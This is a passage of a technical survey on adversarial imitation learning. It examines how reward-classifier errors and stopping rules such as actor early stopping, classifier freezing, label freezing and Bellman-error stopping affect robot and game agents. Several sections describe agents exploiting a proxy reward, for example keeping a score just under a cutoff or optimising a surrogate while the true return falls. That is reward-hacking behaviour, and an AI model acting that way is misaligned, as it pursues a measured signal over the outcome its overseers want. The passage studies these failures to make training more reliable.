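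Some errors even help the policy learn. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple policy that gives each output a score, equal to its log-probability up to a shared constant. The score grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a mediocre output has probability 0.5 and reward 0.5, the best output has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.26, so the mediocre output's score grows about 16 times as fast as the best one's, which can slow the policy's improvement for a long time. If a classifier error cut the mediocre output's reward to 0, only the best output's score would grow. By the same reasoning, too much reward for a poor output can slow learning even if the best output still earns the most.

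False negatives do more damage than false positives when the classifier misses nearly all of the agent's successes, because almost none are then rewarded. This fits the grid-world experiments of Żołna and colleagues, where removing false negatives helped most when there were few demonstrations. Lin and colleagues saw something similar on a real robot arm. Their simplest reward was positive only if the camera image exactly matched the goal image, which ruled out false positives but missed most successes. Training with it eventually diverged, while a version that balanced the rewards and filtered out likely false negatives did nearly as well as the true reward. *TinyV* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that false negatives slow learning at every step when language models learn to reason.

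Which error is more common also depends on how the classifier is trained. A fixed classifier never corrects a false positive, while adversarial retraining removes many of them but adds false negatives. Retraining protects less well against false positives when the classifier also chooses its own positive examples. This happened in Pan and colleagues' tests without the freezing rule, where wrong positives probably did more damage than the agent's mislabelled successes.

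## Stopping rules: what is stopped, on what signal, and when

Classifier errors tend to grow as the agent improves, so stopping part of the training in time can limit the damage. A stopping rule can end an episode, pause the classifier's updates, freeze the labels the classifier trains on, or end the whole training run. Each rule needs a signal to trigger it other than the task reward, which isn't available in this setting.

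### Ending an episode

Suppose a robot arm lifts the block after 40 steps of a 200-step episode and holds it up for the other 160. All 160 successful steps go into the classifier's training data as negatives. Żołna and colleagues reduce the number of such steps with actor early stopping, which ends the episode and starts a new one when the classifier's score has exceeded the median score of the episode so far for 10 consecutive steps. If the score jumps when the block leaves the table, the episode ends about 10 steps later.

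The rule helps because it keeps the agent's data different from the expert's in the one respect that matters for the task, the share of steps spent holding the block. Suppose the agent has matched the expert, who spends 40 steps approaching the block and 160 holding it. Without the rule, holding makes up 80% of both the agent's and the expert's data, so the ideal score is 0.5 for every step and approaching the block earns as much as holding it. With the rule, the agent's episodes last about 50 steps, and holding makes up only 20% of them. The ideal score is then $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$ for holding and $0.2/(0.2+0.8) = 0.2$ for the approach, which gives softplus rewards of 1.61 and 0.22. The classifier can use this difference to lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.50, so it depends less on irrelevant differences.

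Żołna and colleagues compared three versions of the rule on a simulated arm that had to lift a red cube, put it in a box or stack it on a blue cube. The first version ended every episode after 50 steps (2.5 seconds). The second used the classifier's score as described above. The third replaced that score with the true task reward.

The version with the true reward was clearly the best. It can't be used in practice, but its result confirms that successful steps in the agent's data do harm. The version with the classifier's score reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit could also work very well, but no single limit suited every task, and on stacking the results were very sensitive to the limit chosen. The true-reward and score-based versions differ only in when they end episodes, so the gap between them is the performance lost by relying on the classifier's score.

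That score can end an episode too early. If it rises steadily while the arm approaches the block, it is above its past median at almost every step, and the episode can end after half a second, before the arm has touched anything. The score can also fail to end an episode after the agent succeeds, if it depends on irrelevant details, such as where the other blocks lie, and hardly changes with success. In a rough model where each step's score is equally likely to fall above or below the median, only about 9% of 200-step episodes would contain 10 high scores in a row, so most successful steps would stay in the data. The rule therefore works worst when the classifier already relies on irrelevant details, which is the fault the rule is meant to prevent.

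The experiments fit this account. With an ordinary classifier, actor early stopping failed completely on an insertion task and did poorly on a lifting task with two extra blocks. When the expert's gripper had a different colour from the agent's, performance was worse even though a fixed limit ended every episode after 100 steps. The colour is visible from the first image, so shortening the episode does not hide it from the classifier.

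The learning algorithm also has to treat the early end as an interruption, not a real ending. If it counted all later rewards as zero, an agent that reached a high score would lose the reward from the rest of the episode. With the softplus reward, the agent could then earn more by keeping its score just low enough to avoid the cutoff.

Actor early stopping suits classifiers that score single states. In their later work on grid worlds, Żołna and colleagues used a classifier that scored complete runs, and its scores for incomplete runs were unreliable. They describe both actor early stopping and Bahdanau and colleagues' method of discarding the highest-scored states as heuristics. Both methods use a classifier's scores as a rough guide to which behaviour is successful, even though they are meant to protect that same classifier.

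### Pausing the classifier

Another option is to keep all the data but train the classifier less. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) fits a reward model to demonstrations and to comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Training alternates between the reward model and the agent for eight rounds. In each round, the reward model stops training when its loss changes by less than 10% on three consecutive steps. It also stops after 256 passes through the smallest data source, though training rarely reaches that limit.

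They chose this rule because no fixed amount of training suits both kinds of data. Demonstrations usually look very different from the agent's behaviour, so the model quickly learns to separate the two and then starts to overfit. Comparisons between two pieces of the agent's own behaviour take longer to learn.

Brown and colleagues' reward model learns to rank demonstrations above the agent's behaviour rather than to sort examples into two classes. But they also applied the stopping rule to an adversarial imitation method and compared it with fixed numbers of passes through the data. The table gives the final task reward when this method learned from demonstrations alone, with standard errors over 16 runs.

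| Task | Stop at convergence | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 554 ± 146 | 381 ± 131 | 330 ± 156 | 205 ± 133 | −72 ± 93 |
| Lunar Lander | −215 ± 16 | −100 ± 5 | −131 ± 9 | −180 ± 12 | −214 ± 9 |
| Ant | −489 ± 178 | 555 ± 37 | 450 ± 55 | 300 ± 79 | 268 ± 59 |

When the number of passes was fixed, average reward fell with each increase in training on all three tasks, which is good evidence that training the classifier too much is harmful. The convergence rule did not reliably prevent this. It had the highest average on Cliff Walking, though its lead over a single pass is within the noise. On Lunar Lander it did about as badly as eight passes, and on Ant it did far worse than any fixed number. On a fourth task, a running robot, the method failed at every amount of training. When the method also learned from comparisons, the rule had the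 best average on Lunar Lander and again the worst on Ant.

One possible reason is that the condition depends on the relative change in the training loss, so a loss that falls by 11% at every step never meets it. The loss could fall from 0.69 to 0.01 in 37 such steps without triggering a stop, and a classifier that is memorising its demonstrations may produce this kind of fall. A held-out loss would be a better signal, because it would stop falling once the classifier began to memorise.

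*KlaskTron-IL* uses accuracy as the signal instead, freezing the classifier when its accuracy on the agent's samples exceeds 75%. This should give the agent time to catch up. But high accuracy is not always a fault. In the earlier example, the expert always succeeds and an ideal classifier receives only the outcome of each run. It attributes every success to the expert and every failure to the agent, so its accuracy on the agent's runs is one minus the agent's success rate. The rule would freeze this classifier whenever the agent succeeded in fewer than a quarter of its runs, even though the classifier's confidence is then warranted. While the classifier is frozen, a weak agent could learn to exploit its scores.

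Classifier accuracy above 75% on the agent's samples is more suspicious when the agent behaves much like the expert, because it suggests that the classifier has memorised something or found an irrelevant difference. Freezing the classifier at that point keeps it from getting worse, but also preserves the faulty scores that triggered the freeze.

Accuracy on the agent's samples alone can also be misleading, because a classifier that scored everything 0.49 would be right about every agent sample without distinguishing them from the expert's. If the benchmark's reported accuracy of 55–60% covers both classes, we can't tell from it how often the rule froze the classifier. For example, a classifier that was right about 80% of the agent's samples and 35% of the expert's would have an overall accuracy of 57.5%, and the rule would still freeze it.

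The agent played badly. When the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball, the classifier's score stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, a difference of about 0.05 in the softplus reward. The agent drifted towards the centre of the board and issued commands at the permitted limit on 99.65% of steps. The narrow range of scores and the mismatch between the expert's action range and the agent's may both have contributed. The results show that an agent can fail even when its classifier never becomes very confident, but they don't isolate the effect of freezing, because the benchmark combined it with other stabilising measures.

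Pan and colleagues instead freeze the labels. They stop reselecting demonstrations once the selected set barely changes. Without this rule, their agent's reward collapsed.

### Ending the training run

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) does not use a classifier. Its method, soft Q imitation learning, gives every step in a demonstration a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes a reward of 0, with equal numbers of both in each training batch. The algorithm replays the demonstrations, so the agent can learn from their rewards without first reaching the demonstrated states itself.

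Fixed rewards can't become overconfident, but the labelling problem remains. As the agent learns to imitate the expert, more and more expert-like steps enter the data with a reward of 0. The value network can't give two values to the same step, so it effectively learns from the average reward. If the step makes up a share $\rho_E$ of the demonstrations and $\rho_A$ of the agent's stored experience, that average is

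$$\bar r = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E + \lambda \rho_A},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the agent's experience. At the default of $\lambda = 1$, this is the same formula as the ideal classifier's score, except that $\rho_A$ covers everything the agent has done since training began and not just its current behaviour.

The average reward is 1 for a step that only the expert takes and 0.5 for a step that both take equally often. Reddy and colleagues give the general limit for an agent that copies the expert as $1/(1+\lambda)$. Steps that the expert never takes still earn 0, so the agent still earns more by imitating the expert. The batches must be balanced for this to work. If 10,000 demonstrated steps and a million agent steps were mixed in their natural proportions, the average reward for matching the expert would fall to about 0.01.

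Reddy and colleagues report that the fading reward does no harm in practice if training ends once the squared soft Bellman error has converged to a minimum. This error measures how well the value estimates $Q$ agree with the rewards and with each other. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it is

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \Big[r + \gamma \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big]\Big)^2,$$

averaged over the demonstrations with $r=1$ and over the agent's experience with $r=0$.

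The conflict between the labels may explain why the minimum is a reasonable place to stop. If the same step appears equally often with a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, no value estimate can have an average squared error below 0.25. The lowest achievable error therefore rises from about 0 towards 0.25 as the agent's behavior approaches the expert's. Meanwhile, ordinary learning lowers the actual error. Together, these trends could produce a minimum at about the time the agent becomes a good imitator.

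But they could also produce a minimum much earlier. An agent that behaves nothing like the expert creates no conflict between the labels, so the classifier's error can be low even though the agent fails at the task. Anyone using the rule also needs to save earlier versions of the policy, because a minimum can be recognised only after training has passed it.

The method performed well, though only some of the results bear on the stopping rule. In a car-racing game played from images, it scored 704, the same as the expert, while adversarial imitation with the same kind of learning algorithm scored −66. When the car started at a right angle to the track, a situation absent from the demonstrations, the method scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert, −45 for behavioural cloning and −97 for adversarial imitation. These scores come from tests after training, with three training runs per method.

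However, for two simulated robots and a lunar-landing game, Reddy and colleagues reported results from the method's best stretch of 10 or 100 consecutive episodes during training. Picking that stretch requires the true reward. The results show how good the policy became at some point, but not whether the Bellman error would have identified that point.

Fixed rewards do not always make the classifier unnecessary. In Żołna and colleagues' oracle experiment, the same rewards of 1 and 0 failed on lifting with extra blocks, though differences in the learning algorithm and tasks may explain some of the contrast. Methods that do learn a reward also commonly end training early. Reddy and colleagues note that AIRL, which learns a reward meant for reuse, tends to need early stopping to avoid overfitting.

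### A surrogate that keeps rising

Stopping when the surrogate return levels off sounds sensible, but the true return may have peaked long before. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, illustrate this with a toy model in which one number, $\theta$, describes the whole policy. Training sees only the surrogate return, $1 - e^{-\theta}$, which rises for as long as $\theta$ does. The true return subtracts a penalty that grows at a constant rate:

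$$J(\theta) = 1 - e^{-\theta} - c\,\theta.$$

The true return peaks at $e^{-\theta} = c$, where a small increase in $\theta$ raises the surrogate and the penalty by the same amount. With $c = 0.15$, the true return reaches 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the surrogate rises from 0.847 to 0.969.

Chen and colleagues then added noise to the evaluations and stopped training after four evaluations without improvement. Over 400 simulated runs, training stopped at step 9.2 on average, with a true return of 0.560, when the rule used the true return, and at step 19.0, with a true return of 0.547, when it used the surrogate. Stopping on the surrogate still avoided about 84% of the loss in true return from training to step 60.

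This encouraging result depends on the size of the penalty. The surrogate does not contain $c$, so the surrogate rule still stops at about step 19 when $c$ changes. With $c = 0.45$, the true return peaks at 0.19 at step 2 and has fallen to about −0.17 by step 19. It was 0 before training, so an agent trained until the surrogate levelled off would be worse than an untrained one. Stopping when the surrogate levels off is safe only if the harm from further optimisation builds up slowly, and the surrogate does not measure how fast it builds up.

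Chen and colleagues also built the fall in true return into the toy model through their choice of penalty. Their surrogate is a fixed formula, while an adversarial classifier changes during training. The model therefore illustrates the timing problem but does not show how often it occurs.

Chen and colleagues also report a real example from training a language model to use software tools. The model's score on tasks like those in its training data rose from 0.602 to a maximum of 0.718 at step 35. Accuracy on the benchmark they cared about peaked earlier, at 0.545 at step 15. Repeated evaluations of this model can differ by three to five percentage points, so the exact peak is uncertain. The reward here did not come from a classifier of expert behaviour either.

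Even on the right benchmark, the average score can stay steady while accuracy falls in some categories. In another of their runs, the overall score stayed between 59% and 60% from step 25 to step 45, but between steps 30 and 45 accuracy fell from 72% to 68% in one category the training had not targeted and from 61% to 53% in another. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by testing each on held-out examples of the target task. This doesn't settle what to measure for an agent without a task reward.

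### Classifier accuracy as a signal

Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *TAD* that the classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to task success, although measuring it requires no extra computation. They trained a large robot policy, the student, to put objects on a plate in simulation. A stronger policy supplied recorded behaviour at the start, and a classifier compared the stronger policy's joint positions with the student's.

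The student began with a success rate of 26.2%. In one early configuration, the classifier's accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, and the student finished at 25.4%. Weaker classifier training lowered its accuracy to 70–80%, but the student's success rate stayed at about 26%. In a later configuration, the classifier received only joint positions and had an accuracy of about 78%, and the student finished at 26.2%.

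With the same classifier recipe and a policy learning rate 25 times as high, success reached 68.8%. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gain. Anyone who had blamed the classifier and stopped early would have kept a policy that had learned almost nothing. Lack of progress can mean that the reward is useless or that the policy is learning too slowly from a useful reward, and the classifier's accuracy does not distinguish the two.

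Task success can also plateau when further improvement is still possible. The improved policy scored 68.8% at step 150 and 66.4% at step 280. When Zhu and Wang continued from step 150 with four passes over each batch of experience instead of one, success reached 76.6% at step 300. They used no new recordings from the stronger policy. Each figure comes from 256 test runs of a single trained policy, so the gain of 7.8 points is only about two standard errors. The evidence is firmer on a stricter measure, success at the end of the run, which rose from 46.5% to 58.6%.

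A brief peak in success is just as unreliable a signal. When Zhu and Wang replaced the classifier's reward with random noise, success during training still peaked at 42%. The policy chose actions partly at random during training but not in the final tests, so the 42% isn't directly comparable with the initial 26.2%. But anyone saving the policy at its highest success rate could easily have mistaken this peak for learning.

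Together with the poor play in *KlaskTron-IL*, these results make both high and low classifier accuracy weak signals. A classifier should be accurate when the agent is bad, but high accuracy is suspicious when the agent is good. Interpreting high accuracy therefore requires knowing how good the agent is, which is what one is trying to find out.

### Held-out demonstrations and distance from the expert

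Low scores on held-out demonstrations are a more specific warning that the classifier is overfitting, and one can use them to pause its training without knowing the task reward. They are less useful for deciding when to end the whole run, because the policy may still be improving when the classifier starts to overfit, or may already have stopped improving for another reason.

The test also uses expert demonstrations that could have trained the classifier. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations for their test. All the images in one demonstration share the same starting layout, so 25 demonstrations provide only 25 independent tests of whether the classifier has memorised layouts. If about half of them score above 0.5, the standard error on that share is 10 percentage points, so the test can detect severe overfitting but not a gradual drift.

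Another possible signal is the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, measured for instance with the Wasserstein distance that Chirra and colleagues used in their search for a reward formula. This measure does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier's errors cannot distort it. But it weights each difference by its size, and even a small difference can make the agent fail the task. For example, a gripper that closes one centimetre to the side of the block is very close to the expert's position but picks up nothing.

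The joint positions in TAD leave out where the object is and how the gripper relates to it, and Zhu and Wang acknowledge that similar joint positions can accompany different outcomes. Adding the object's position would help, but someone would then have to decide which quantities matter and how much, which is close to writing a reward by hand.

In *KlaskTron-IL*, behavioural cloning imitated the expert better with more data, but its results in the game did not improve. As the training data grew from 80,000 to 5 million steps, the policy's predictions of the expert's actions in held-out states improved steadily, from explaining 44% of the variation to 67%. At every data size, the policy stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert, averaged over five training runs. The predictions were tested in states the expert had visited, but the game results depended on the states the policy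 reached itself. A distance computed on the agent's own runs would avoid this problem, but it would still require choosing what to measure.

### A few human checks

A person can watch the agent and count its successes. This measures the outcome directly, but a small number of runs gives only a rough estimate. If the arm lifts the block in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. It would take about 500 runs of each policy to distinguish reliably between the success rates of 68.8% and 76.6% in TAD.

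Twenty runs are enough to detect a collapse, however, because a fall from 16 successes to 4 is far too large to be chance. With 10-second episodes like those in the experiments of Żołna and colleagues, watching 20 runs of each of ten saved policies would take a little over half an hour, plus the time to reset the objects.

Choosing the best of the ten policies also overstates its success rate. If all ten had a true success rate of 70%, the best would typically score about 85% in 20 runs each. The selected policy therefore needs a fresh set of runs to estimate its success rate. Published figures that report the best point in training can be inflated for the same reason.

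The person also has to decide what success means. In one run described by Zhu and Wang, the robot placed the object on the plate, then grasped it again and took it away. This is a success if reaching the goal once is enough, but not if the object must be on the plate at the end. For their best policy, success rates under the two definitions differed by 18 percentage points. Actor early stopping could make such behaviour more common, since an agent whose practice episodes end soon after each success gets little practice at leaving the object in place.

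Checking every step of training by hand is impractical, so human checks cannot replace the signals that end individual episodes. They are better suited to the few decisions about the policy as a whole, such as which saved version to keep. Singh and colleagues instead used human answers during training as new examples for the classifier. The same person could provide these answers and judge the saved versions, as long as the final test used runs that were not in the classifier's data.

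### Whether stopping is enough

One objection to stopping rules is that they don't correct the underlying errors. The classifier still uses the wrong features after its updates stop, and an agent that stops training keeps whatever faults it has. The opposing view is that the errors do little harm until late in training, so a simple rule is enough if it triggers in time.

In Żołna and colleagues' experiments on two lifting tasks, actor early stopping was sufficient only when the classifier had few irrelevant details to exploit. On the plain task, an agent trained with an ordinary classifier and early stopping did as well as one whose classifier was trained with constraining sets. With two extra blocks on the table, it earned only about a sixth as much reward.

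Whether stopping helps probably depends on when the classifier starts making errors. If the policy becomes good before then, stopping can preserve it. There may never be a good moment to stop if the classifier can identify the expert from the first image, by the layout of the blocks or the colour of the gripper, or if the policy learns so slowly that the classifier's errors begin first.

Stopping can also be combined with repairing the classifier. The constrained classifier's results relied on actor early stopping, which removes successes from the agent's data. This leaves a relevant difference between that data and the demonstrations for the classifier to use, while the constraining sets keep it from using irrelevant ones.

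A stopping rule is also riskier when its decision is hard to undo. Someone who saves the policy at regular intervals can let training run too long, using some extra computing time, and then go back to an earlier version. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, the policy from step 10 would still be available at step 60. It is therefore safer to train for longer and choose a saved policy afterwards than to rely on a rule to end training at the right step, though choosing well still requires some measure of success. Ending episodes, pausing the classifier and freezing labels are harder to reverse because each changes the data or rewards that all later training depends on.
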